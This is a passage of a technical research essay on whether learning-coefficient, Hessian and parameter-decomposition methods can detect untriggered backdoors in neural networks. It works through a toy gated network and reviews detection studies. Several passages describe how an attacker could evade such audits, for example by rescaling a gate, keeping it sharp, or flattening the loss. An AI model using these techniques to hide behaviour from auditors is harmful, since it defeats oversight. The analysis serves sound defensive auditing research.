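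By the definition above, however, the two solutions have the same coefficient if the loss is squared error at that one point. The loss depends on the weights only through *f*(1), which always changes with *θ*₁, so every solution has exactly one curved direction and a coefficient of 1/2. This is awkward for Skalse's argument but illustrates the present objection. The functions 1 and *x*⁴ agree at *x* = 1, the only input in the data, so they have the same coefficient even though they give 1 and 16 at *x* = 2.

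A commenter then suggested that the "loss landscape", meaning the loss at every setting of the weights, might already contain all the relevant information. Skalse at first answered that with unlimited data the landscape would at least determine what each setting computes on inputs from the data distribution. He later withdrew this as wrong outside a narrow special case. The loss at each setting is one number, so two functions that behave differently on D can have the same loss if their different mistakes average out to the same number.

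### Patterns too rare to register

A trigger that occurs rarely in the data is a less clear-cut case than one that never occurs. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, have a theorem about such rare triggers. They treat text as a table of probabilities that one string of tokens follows another, and break the table into "modes", or patterns ordered by strength. For example, one mode in a large corpus pairs contexts such as "in response" and "in order" with the continuation "to". The simplest possible mode pairs a string with a continuation that always follows it and never follows anything else. Its strength is the square root of the string's probability, so a pattern that occurs once in a million strings has a strength of 0.001.

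Deleting the modes below some cut-off leaves a simplified distribution. Chen and Murfet show that, under certain conditions, estimates of the learning coefficient are nearly the same for the real distribution and the simplified one. The estimates describe the model's geometry only with respect to the stronger patterns.

To see what the conditions demand, one has to know how the estimate works. Nobody can compute *V*(*ε*) for a large model. Lau and colleagues instead start a random walk at the trained weights *w\**. At each step the walk moves a little downhill on the loss, receives some random noise, and feels a pull back towards *w\**. The estimate is

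$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left[\,\text{average loss along the walk} - \text{loss at } w^*\right],$$

where *n* is the number of data points and *β*, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the walk responds to the loss. If the deleted patterns have little influence on the gradients, the walk takes almost the same path without them. If they also have little influence on the loss itself, the average barely changes.

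Chen and Murfet defend the first condition partly by arguing that a model has no useful gradient towards patterns it can't yet learn. That argument doesn't apply to a backdoor, which the model has already learned. But the conditions may hold anyway, because the average weights each pattern's influence by how often it occurs. A rare enough trigger has no noticeable effect on the average unless its gradients are enormous.

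The theorem also requires the loss to be fairly smooth along the walk. With the settings the paper reports for a model of 6.9 billion weights, the largest curvature along the walk can be at most 30. The paper cites a small image network whose largest curvature was about 150, but gives no figure for large language models. It suggests that modest changes to the settings would raise the limit to that order of magnitude. So the theorem makes the insensitivity plausible for real measurements but doesn't yet prove it.

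As *β* increases, patterns that were too rare to affect the estimate begin to count. A higher *β* might therefore help an auditor detect a rare trigger, but only if the trigger appears somewhere in the data, because a pattern with zero frequency contributes nothing to the estimate at any *β*.

None of these works is about backdoors, but the objection follows from the definitions alone. It is debatable how much the objection matters once an analyst is willing to move the weights further.

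### Larger steps

The Hessian and the exact learning coefficient describe what happens very close to the trained weights. Further out, the two gated networks differ even on D. Lower *b* from 3 to 0.5, and the gate opens for half of the ordinary inputs. With *w* = 1 and *b* between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = \frac{c^2(1 - b)^3}{6}.$$

At *b* = 0.5 this is about 2.08 when *c* = 10 and 0 when *c* = 0. An analyst who tried the move would learn that something lay behind the gate without seeing *x*₂ = 5. Backdoor detectors that perturb a model's weights and observe its outputs work on the same principle.

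Making the right move is difficult without knowing where the gate is. The gate starts to open on D only when *b* falls below 1, a drop of 2. Gaussian noise added to *b* lowers it that far about 3 times in 100,000 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 2 times in 100 if it is 1. Even then the effect may be slight, since the loss is still only 0.017 at *b* = 0.9.

The same noise also raises the loss when it is added to ordinary weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the loss on average by about 0.09 when added to *b* and by 0.5 when added to *w*. A careful analyst with a clean copy of this network for comparison could detect the difference, but the gate's share of the increase would be very hard to notice in a network with thousands of weights like *w*.

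The random walk used to estimate the learning coefficient takes finite steps, so it could in principle reach the gate. But the steps are tiny, and at the settings Chen and Murfet report, the pull towards the trained weights limits a weight that has no effect on the loss to a standard deviation of about 0.06. Reaching the gate would take a move of about 35 standard deviations.

The distance to the gate also depends on how the network is parameterized. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, the gate 10 × ReLU(*x*₂ − 3) is identical to 0.1 × ReLU(100*x*₂ − 300). In the second version, the bias has to move by 200 before the gate starts to open on D, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 will never move it that far. An attacker who expected this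 kind of test could rescale the gate without changing the network's behavior. A defender could undo the rescaling by putting every neuron into a standard form before adding noise, but would have to think of doing so.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses weight changes differently. It samples many sets of weights near the trained ones that keep the training loss low, and records how the loss on each input varies across them. Inputs whose losses rise and fall together presumably rely on the same parts of the network. In a small model trained on both addition and division, this pattern separated the two kinds of problem almost completely.

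This approach uses flat directions. In the gated network, *b* and *c* can drift without raising the loss on D, but the same drift would make the output on *x*₂ = 5 vary, much more when *c* = 10 than when *c* = 0. However, Adam and colleagues measure the loss on inputs that the analyst supplies, and an analyst who could supply *x*₂ = 5 could simply have run the network on it.

### Smooth gates

A ReLU gate below its threshold outputs exactly zero, which makes the objection look tidier than it is. Most language models use smooth activation functions that approach zero without reaching it, so a closed gate leaks a little on every input. One smooth version of ReLU is

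$$s_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\log\left(1 + e^{kz}\right),$$

which comes closer to ReLU as *k* grows. Putting it into the network with *c* = 10 and *b* = 3 gives the following, on the same D as before:

| Gate | Most it adds to an output on D | Curvature along *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, *k* = 1 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| Smooth, *k* = 3 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Smooth, *k* = 10 | 0.000000002 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 |

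All four gates still add at least 20 to the output at *x*₂ = 5. The first leaks so much that ordinary testing would catch it. The second has an effect on ordinary outputs that is easy to overlook, but its curvature is small but measurable. The third has a curvature of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is indistinguishable from zero in standard double-precision arithmetic when *w* has a curvature of 1.

In the exact theory, any leak, however small, gives the two networks different learning coefficients. With the smooth gate at *k* = 10 and the behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, the backdoored network has a coefficient of 3/2, because all three weights now affect the outputs on D. The network with *c* = 0 has a coefficient of 1, because *b* still has no effect when *c* multiplies the gate by zero. But this difference appears only in the limit where the permitted loss goes to zero. If the weights stay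 within 1 of their trained values and the permitted loss is well above a billionth, both networks still give a coefficient of 1/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend measuring the coefficient at a finite loss for this kind of reason. Their example is the loss *a*²*w*² + *w*⁴ with a very small *a*, which has a coefficient of 1/4 at ordinary scales and 1/2 once the permitted loss is far below *a*⁴. They would treat the faint *a*²*w*² term as noise. That is sensible for someone trying to understand a network's main algorithm, but it would also discard a well-made backdoor.

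Critics have often pointed to the gap between the exact theory and what can be measured. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theory's results for unlimited data, but argues that with finite data the errors could be very large in networks with so many weights. Skalse notes that the theory assumes an "analytic" loss, roughly one smooth enough to be described by a power series, which ReLU networks don't have. He says one can replace ReLU with a smooth function that is almost the same, but that this may cause problems when combined with the theory's assumption of infinite data. The gate is an example, since replacing ReLU with *s*₁₀ changes the outputs on D by at most about two billionths but triples the backdoored network's exact coefficient.

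How much smoothness helps an auditor therefore depends on how much the gate leaks on D. A small leak may show up in curvature measurements, much as fine-tuning can leave faint traces in a model's ordinary activations. Whether real backdoors leak that much depends on how they were trained, and an attacker who knows about the test has good reason to make the gate sharp.

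## Whether parameter decomposition escapes the objection

Curvature can't tell the two gated networks apart because it measures only how the loss changes when the weights move. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into parameter components, vectors in parameter space that add up to the original weights, and tries to choose them so that each does one job. If the components must account for all the weights, a backdoor has to be somewhere among them, whether or not any input in D triggers it. In the gated network, the value *c* = 10 would have to appear in the sum.

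Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the newest version of parameter decomposition, contrasts the method with sparse autoencoders in its *Paper Summary*. It says sparse autoencoders decode a model's activations on a dataset, "not the model itself". But decomposition methods use data too, to determine where to divide the weights. The objection could therefore apply to the individual components even if it doesn't apply to their sum.

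### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It uses the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, and argues that a single vector in parameter space holds this fact, even if the weights involved are scattered over several layers. Moving the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but an analyst could delete the vector without changing the output on any other input. APD looks for components that are simple, add up to the network's weights, and are needed only a few at a time. It required a lot of computation because each component was as large as the whole network.

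*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation required by splitting each weight matrix separately into simple components, and tests whether a component matters by removing random amounts of it. APD and SPD both recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks. Both methods use the network's training data to measure how few components it needs.

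Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a whole language model. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, and they trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. VPD works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

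Each term *u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub>*ᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent and responds to activations along *v<sub>c</sub>* by adding *u<sub>c</sub>* to the output. The remainder Δ, called the Delta-component, is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the sum is always exact.

2. A separate neural network, the causal importance network, reads the model's activations on an input and gives every subcomponent a score *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. A score of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not change the output, and a score of 1 means that it has to stay. The Delta-component always has a score of 0.

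3. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask *m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with a score of 1 stays whole, while one with a score of 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. In stochastic ablation the values of *r* are random. In adversarial ablation an optimiser searches for the values that do the most damage.

4. Training compares the altered model's outputs with the original's, and adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the difference.

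Trying many combinations of removals is important because two pieces can cancel each other out. Removing both would then change nothing, even though the model depends on each when the other is present.

The quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Depends on data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals found | Yes |
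| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals | Yes |
| Importance minimality | High importance scores | Yes |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | Yes |
| Delta-L2 | The size of the Delta-component | No |

### Where an unused mechanism would go

What happens to a backdoor that the data never triggers is a matter of inference from these losses, not an experimental finding. Take the simplest backdoor, a single pattern *σuv*ᵀ in one weight matrix, where *u* and *v* have length 1. Suppose that *v · a* is zero for every activation vector *a* that arises on the data, including when the method removes other pieces. The pattern can't vanish, but it could end up in any of these places:

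- It could stay in the Delta-component. Removing it doesn't change any output on the data, so the four data-dependent losses are unaffected. But the Delta-L2 loss rises. Bushnaq and colleagues gave that loss a weight of 10 million and averaged it over about 28 million weights, so a pattern of strength *σ* = 1 would cost about 0.35. At the end of training, the two reconstruction losses together contributed about 0.41.
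- It could have a subcomponent to itself. The importance network can score this subcomponent 0 on every input, so it costs nothing. This is what an auditor would want.
- It could be spread over subcomponents that do other jobs. If *u* is a combination of their output directions, *u* = Σ *α<sub>c</sub>u<sub>c</sub>*, then

$$\sum_c u_c\,(v_c + \sigma\alpha_c v)^\top = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \sigma u v^\top.$$

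In the last case, each subcomponent still has rank one and behaves exactly as before on the data, because *v · a* is zero. All five losses are the same as if the backdoor had its own subcomponent. The losses therefore penalize leaving a strong pattern in the Delta-component, but they don't favor isolating that pattern in its own subcomponent.

The training procedure makes spreading look more likely. Before the main training, Bushnaq and colleagues ran 400 steps that adjusted the subcomponents only to match the weights. Since the subcomponents start random, these steps probably scatter a backdoor over many of them. The main training then reorganises whatever the data activates, but it doesn't bring the backdoor's fragments together. It doesn't shrink them either, because they used no weight decay on the subcomponents.

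The frequency loss is meant to separate unrelated computations that share a subcomponent, a problem Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of in some decompositions. It penalizes one subcomponent that is important on half the inputs more than two that are each important on a quarter. But a computation that the data never activates doesn't increase the number of inputs on which its subcomponent is important, so moving it to a separate subcomponent doesn't lower the loss.

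A faint pattern might also stay in the Delta-component. The query and key matrices, which help attention heads choose which tokens to draw on, are 768 by 768 in this model, but each had only 512 subcomponents. A sum of 512 rank-one pieces can't match a full-rank matrix of that size, and the Delta-L2 loss is lowest when the remainder consists of the matrix's weakest directions.

Parameter decomposition is much more likely to find a backdoor if the trigger occurs in the data, even rarely. Rarity matters less than it does for curvature because, in VPD, the error from leaving out the backdoor and the penalty for marking it as important both shrink with the trigger's frequency, so rarity doesn't change which is larger. Each use of a subcomponent adds about 0.0002 to the importance loss, plus a frequency penalty that is small for rare subcomponents. Leaving out a backdoor that visibly changes the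 output would add far more to the loss.

The practical limit is how often the trigger appears in the data used to train the decomposition. That training used about 13 billion tokens, so a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 13,000 times, and one that occurs once in a billion would have appeared about 13 times. A developer who decomposed a model using its poisoned training data might therefore isolate the backdoor, but an outside auditor using clean text would not.

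One of the paper's experiments gives this some support. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents that respond to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. When they changed what one of these subcomponents adds to the model's activations, the model began to complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. Much like a backdoor, this is a narrow behaviour with a specific trigger, but the trigger occurs in the training text. The researchers also admit they picked an example that looked easy.

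### A lookup table that adds up to the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues give their own counterexample to show how little the sum guarantees. For each example in the dataset, it uses an invented component that reproduces the network's output on that example, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component equals the original weights minus all the invented ones and has an importance of 0 on every example. The components add up to the original weights and reproduce every output in the dataset, using only one component at a time.

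But the invented components are a giant lookup table, which one could build without looking inside the network. The last component contains the network's real mechanisms, including any backdoor, together with the negatives of all the invented components. An analyst who trusted the importance scores would ignore that last component.

The example explains why VPD requires unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination. If the only test were to remove them all at once, the lookup table would pass. When some are left in, they interfere with the component for the current example and ruin its output. The stricter test therefore rejects the lookup table, but it doesn't reject a scattered backdoor. The optimiser searches for damaging combinations of removals only on inputs from the dataset, where no combination makes the backdoor's fragments affect an output.

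Bushnaq and colleagues suggest saving money by decomposing a model on a subset of the data. They note that this "would not surface all the model's subcomponents", only those relevant to the subset. Decomposing on the full training set has the same limitation, because that set is also only a subset of the inputs the model can accept.

### What the measurements imply for other inputs

VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. Of these, 9,972 were "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 had an importance above zero at any one token.

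The other 28,940 subcomponents played almost no role on the data, but they may still contain weights. A subcomponent that is fully important once in ten million tokens would be among them. But most of them probably exist because the researchers supplied more subcomponents than the method needed. When the researchers varied the supply eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count.

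An idle subcomponent is also hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often by showing it passages on which each one was important. They say the rest fired too rarely for reliable labels. If a subcomponent never fires, there are no such passages to show the model.

To test how much the subcomponents capture, the researchers removed only the Delta-component. The loss on ordinary text rose from 2.71 to 2.72, about the same as the original model's loss after 82.4% of its training. The Delta-component therefore contributes slightly to the model's performance on ordinary text. This loss doesn't measure its role on other inputs, since removing a backdoor stored in the Delta-component would leave the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

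Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, equivalent to 11.8% of the training. Stripping a model down in this way might also remove a dormant backdoor, but it would make the model much worse and would not reveal what the backdoor did.

The importance scores are least trustworthy on a triggered input. By its reported dimensions, the importance network has about eight times as many weights as the model it describes, and it was trained only on the training data. If it scored the backdoor's subcomponents 0 when the trigger arrived, its explanation would omit them even though they produced the output. A simpler measure is how strongly the incoming activations point along *v<sub>c</sub>*. A sudden strong response from an idle subcomponent could serve as a run-time alarm, but only after someone had sent the trigger.

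Even on ordinary text, a score of 0 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The next table shows how far the model's outputs diverge from the original's when an optimiser removes supposedly unimportant pieces:

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original outputs |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most about 10.8. With enough optimisation steps, the optimiser finds removals that give a far higher divergence, although every piece it alters is supposed to be at least partly dispensable. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like. If the scores can be this wrong on familiar text, an auditor has little reason to rely on them for inputs that were not used to train the decomposition.

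### Searching what is left over

A defender of decomposition could reply that an auditor doesn't need the backdoor isolated in a single component. The method separates the weights that explain ordinary behaviour from those that don't, and the auditor could search the second group, which consists of the Delta-component and the idle subcomponents. This is an advantage over curvature, because the leftover weights of the gated network would show whether *c* was 10 or 0.

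The search works better when the backdoor is more concentrated. At the end of training, the Delta-component's entries had a typical size of about 0.0015. A random 768-by-768 matrix with entries of that size has no direction stronger than about 0.09, so a backdoor stored as a single pattern of strength 1 would stand out clearly. If the same backdoor were divided evenly into a thousand patterns across the 24 matrices, each would have a strength of about 0.03, too weak to distinguish from the noise. This is a concern because the mechanism that recognises language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models is spread thinly over many attention heads.

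The idle subcomponents may be even noisier. A network starts training with random weights, and only weight decay shrinks them in directions that the data never activates. With the learning rate and weight decay that Bushnaq and colleagues report for their model, the usual form of weight decay would leave about a fifth of each starting value. These flat directions can therefore contain many harmless random values.

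Interference between circuits can also cause false alarms. Theoretical work suggests that a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, but each inactive circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.1. An optimiser that removed all the negative contributions and kept the positive ones would shift it by about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. A large effect from removing inactive pieces therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that there is a hidden mechanism.

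Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points and keeping whatever recurs could filter out noise, but the existing results aren't encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its nearest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. The output directions alone had a similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for conventionally trained transcoders, an activation-based method. The researchers suspect that many different decompositions may be equally valid. Idle subcomponents should vary even more from run to run, because no data constrains them.

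A scattered backdoor is a worse problem because some of its fragments may be in active subcomponents, where a search of the leftovers would miss them. An auditor could avoid this with a simpler search, by recording the activations that enter each matrix on ordinary data, finding the directions those activations never use, and checking what the matrix would do with them. For the single-pattern backdoor, this recovers *σuv*ᵀ however the decomposition has divided it, along with any leftover random weights. In the gated network, the gate's output is always zero on D, so the search finds the weight applied to it, *c* = 10. So in the idealised case where the reply works best, the auditor doesn't need a decomposition. But real networks have few directions that ordinary data never uses, and a good decomposition might help to analyse the rest.

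Bushnaq and colleagues also propose applying VPD to the change in weights produced by fine-tuning. This would remove most of the ordinary structure before the search began, but it requires the original model's weights.

### Larger models and a missing test

Attempts to apply decomposition to larger models have so far increased its dependence on data. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on single matrices from three larger models. They showed a language model four passages on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they built the other method and VPD normally decomposes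 a whole model together. But VPD stayed near chance on Gemma and Qwen even when they ignored its low importance scores, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

Cao and colleagues get their better results by tying each weight component to a feature of the activations. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which components the model uses. They also drop the requirement that the components add up to the weights, because they found that the losses used to enforce it gave mixed or worse results. Their components need only reproduce what a matrix does to the activations it receives in the data. A backdoor pattern with *v · a* = 0 has no effect on those activations, so the decomposition can omit it, and the objection applies fully to this method.

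The evidence on VPD comes from ordinary text, so it can't show where VPD would put an untriggered backdoor. A direct test would be to plant a backdoor in the 67-million-weight model and decompose the model twice, once on clean text and once on text that includes the trigger. The experimenters would know the trigger, so they could trace which subcomponents carried the backdoor in each run. If the clean run put it in one or two idle subcomponents, the inference from the losses would be too pessimistic, and searching idle subcomponents would be a practical way to audit a model.

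## Curvature measured on clean, triggered and chosen data

Researchers have sometimes found that the loss is much sharper in models known to contain backdoors than in clean ones, which seems to contradict the objection. Whether this would help an auditor depends on which inputs they used to measure the curvature.

### Sharper loss in backdoored image classifiers

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, trained image classifiers with 14 kinds of backdoor. In most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added a trigger to 10% of the training images and gave those images the attacker's chosen label. They summarised the Hessian by its largest eigenvalue, the greatest curvature in any direction, and by its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

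They list the largest eigenvalue for eight backdoored models, and it ranges from 514 to 718. Their plots show a clean model settling at a much flatter point. They infer that learning two tasks at once pushes training into a sharper minimum, and that flattening the loss should remove the backdoor.

Their method, FIP, fine-tunes the model on a few clean images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) to minimise

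$$L(\theta) + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar{F}_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar{\theta}_i)^2.$$

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, the average product of gradients of the model's log-probabilities. Its trace is a substitute for the trace of the Hessian that takes less compute to calculate, so the second term penalises sharpness. The third term keeps each weight that clean predictions depend on near its original value θ̄<sub>i</sub>.

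The next table compares FIP with a method that prunes suspicious neurons. Before treatment, all four backdoors worked on 100% of triggered images.

| Backdoor | Largest eigenvalue before | After pruning | After FIP | Attack success after pruning | Attack success after FIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 8.42 | 2.79 | 6.87% | 1.86% |
| Blend | 715.5 | 8.65 | 2.43 | 5.77% | 0.38% |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 9.41 | 2.74 | 5.78% | 2.64% |
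| Dynamic | 564.2 | 11.34 | 1.19 | 8.73% | 1.17% |

Karim and colleagues computed these eigenvalues on data that included the trigger, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that curvature can reveal backdoors. Their introduction describes the sharpness as relative to the clean distribution, but their appendix explains that they used the training images, including triggered ones, with their *true* labels. They computed each Hessian on a single batch of 200 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a random batch of that size would contain about 20 triggered images.

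That choice can make the loss sharp by itself. A backdoored model confidently gives the attacker's label to a triggered image, so its loss against the true label is high, and small changes to the backdoor's weights can change that loss a lot. For example, if 10% of the inputs to the gated network from earlier have *x*₂ = 5, and the wanted output is always *x*₁, the largest curvature is about 11.4 with the backdoor (*c* = 10) and 1 without it (*c* = 0). When the triggered inputs are removed, it is 1 for both networks.

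The paper's theoretical argument has the same limitation. The paper separately bounds how fast the gradient can change for clean and triggered images, argues that the bound is larger for triggered images, and concludes that the backdoored model's loss is less smooth. The argument implies nothing about the loss on clean images alone. A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that the curvature is larger.

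### What flattening does to a backdoor

The fall in curvature after treatment is also ambiguous, because a model that has lost its backdoor labels most triggered images correctly. Their contribution to the loss and its curvature should therefore shrink however the backdoor was removed. The largest eigenvalue fell from several hundred to around 10 even with the pruning method, which has no sharpness penalty.

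Karim and colleagues also ran FIP without its sharpness penalty. Across eight backdoors, attack success still fell from about 100% to between 2.7% and 6.4%, compared with 0.1% to 2.6% for the full method. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the penalty lowered attack success further.

That result suggests that not every backdoor behaves like a closed gate. In the gated network, neither the clean loss nor a sharpness penalty computed on clean data would change *b* or *c*, so FIP would leave the backdoor intact. The image backdoors evidently shared enough weights with ordinary classification for clean training to disrupt them. Some backdoors in language models have survived similar treatment, so we can't assume that every backdoor shares weights in this way.

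An attacker can also flatten the model's loss in advance. When the researchers added a sharpness penalty while training a BadNets backdoor, attack success fell as the penalty grew, but it was still 76% at the strongest setting, where clean accuracy had dropped only from 93.0% to 91.7%. A backdoor can therefore usually work even when the loss is fairly flat.

### Comparing clean data with triggered data

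In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) measured curvature separately on clean and triggered samples. They considered a defender who already knows the trigger and computes the largest Hessian eigenvalue on each set. Training tends to end where this eigenvalue is large, so if it is large and similar on both sets, the model was probably trained on both.

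The test identified backdoors that came from poisoned training data. It failed on the study's other backdoored models, where the curvature value was 1.5 to 100 times *smaller* on triggered samples than on clean ones. So a curvature test can miss a backdoor even when the defender has the trigger.

Neither study shows how a backdoor appears in a Hessian computed on clean data alone, which is what an auditor would want to know. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closest. They trained a network of about 12,500 weights to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it further to install a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern of random noise. The finished network classified 93.5% of clean digits correctly, and the backdoor worked 97.6% of the time.

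They then computed the Hessian on trusted data and sorted its eigenvectors from sharp to flat. The first 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length on clean digits, while triggered digits required 1,605. The weight difference that installed the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

This supports the objection because, on clean data, the backdoor lay mostly in directions where the loss was flat. But the separation was only partial, since the gradients of triggered digits also overlapped with the sharp directions. The experiment used one very small network and one kind of trigger, and the researchers say that larger models may behave differently.

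### A learning coefficient for chosen data

A defender of curvature methods can reply that analysts don't have to use D. The same weights have a different loss on a different dataset, and therefore a different curvature.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) make the choice of data explicit in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Their data-refined coefficient keeps the trained weights *w\** and changes only the loss, replacing the loss on D with the loss *L*<sub>D′</sub> on a chosen distribution D′. A second refinement lets only some of the weights move, such as those of one attention head. The researchers combined the two to study how attention heads specialise while a small language model trains. This let them ask, for instance, whether a head matters more for computer code than for general text.

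To apply this to a backdoor, an analyst must choose which outputs count as correct. If D′ contains triggered inputs with their true answers, the trained weights are not at a minimum of the loss. In the gated network, raising *b* or lowering *c* would reduce the loss. The volume then no longer describes a valley around *w\**, and the usual estimate of the coefficient can be negative. The analyst can avoid this by using the model's own outputs as the targets, which makes the trained weights a minimum on any dataset.

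Even then, the coefficient may not reveal much. Let D′ consist entirely of inputs with *x*₂ = 5, with the network's own outputs as targets. The loss near the backdoored network is

$$L_{D'} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c(5-b) - 20\right)^2,$$

and for the network without a backdoor the 20 becomes 0. Each loss has two curved directions, so the coefficient is 1 for *both* networks. It counts the directions that affect the output without recording what the weights currently do. The Hessian does distinguish them here, because the largest curvature is 104 in one network and 4 in the other.

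So choosing the right data doesn't guarantee that a given measure will separate a backdoored model from a clean one.

### Comparing how inputs respond to the same weight changes

Instead of computing one number for a whole dataset, an analyst can compare inputs with one another. This is the purpose of the loss kernel, the method of Adam and colleagues for finding inputs that rely on the same parts of a network. They draw weight settings from

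$$p(w) \propto e^{-\beta L(w)}\, e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2}.$$

The first factor favours weights with a low training loss and the second favours weights near the trained ones. The kernel of two inputs *z* and *z′* is the covariance of their losses over these settings:

$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w \sim p}\left[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\right].$$

The covariance is positive if the same weight changes damage the model's answers to both inputs, and it should be near zero if the two answers depend on separate weights.

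Adam and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic model that used different vocabularies for addition and division, which encouraged it to learn separate mechanisms. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero, while those within each operation were much larger. The kernel also separated the trivial division problems, those with a numerator of zero, into a small group. On photographs, it grouped dogs with dogs and birds with birds, although that is partly a test of visual similarity.

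However, division problems were common in the training data, whereas a trigger is absent from D. This absence can help the loss kernel. In the gated network, for example, drift in *b* and *c* changed the output on the triggered input but not the loss on D.

### Checking an input when it arrives

Lyons Keenan and colleagues turned this idea into a detector for models in use. They assume that the defender has the weights and a small trusted set, meaning inputs on which the model is known to answer for normal reasons. The detector works as follows:

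1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the same kind of random walk that estimates the learning coefficient, using the loss on the sampling set.
3. At every step, record the loss on each reference input and on the new input. The model's original answer to the new input serves as its target, because nobody has supplied a correct one.
4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each reference input, and average the results:

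$$S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Corr}_w\left[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\right].$$

Here *x* is the new input, *ŷ* is the model's original answer to it, and *z*₁ to *z<sub>m</sub>* are the trusted reference inputs. A low score means the reference inputs don't account for how the new answer depends on the weights. For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since an ordinary picture of a cat needs to resemble only other pictures of cats.

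The approximate theory explains why flatness helps. To first order, the covariance is

$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x),$$

where *H* is the Hessian on trusted data. A direction with curvature *κ* has the weight 1/(*βκ* + *γ*), so flat directions count for most. If an ordinary input's gradient lies in sharp directions and a triggered input's gradient lies in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

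The derivation assumes a Hessian with no flat directions, but real networks have them, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer it as intuition. It also predicts that detection should succeed when a measure combining how much the triggered gradients lie in flat directions and how little they overlap with the trusted gradients exceeds 1. In their small digit network it was 1.15, only slightly above that threshold.

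In the gated network, the detector works for the reason the theory gives, but it also responds to an input being unlike anything in D, which is harmless. Suppose the walk moves all three weights by small, independent amounts with equal variance. The losses on any two ordinary inputs then have a correlation of 1, because both depend only on *w*. For a triggered input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 5, the correlation with an ordinary input drops to about 0.01. But the same input has a correlation of only 0.2 in the network without a backdoor, because weight *c*, which is zero there, begins to affect the output at *x*₂ = 5 as it drifts.

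### How well the detector works

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues covered 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor, with 5% of the training data poisoned. They scored each defence by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy}\right),$$

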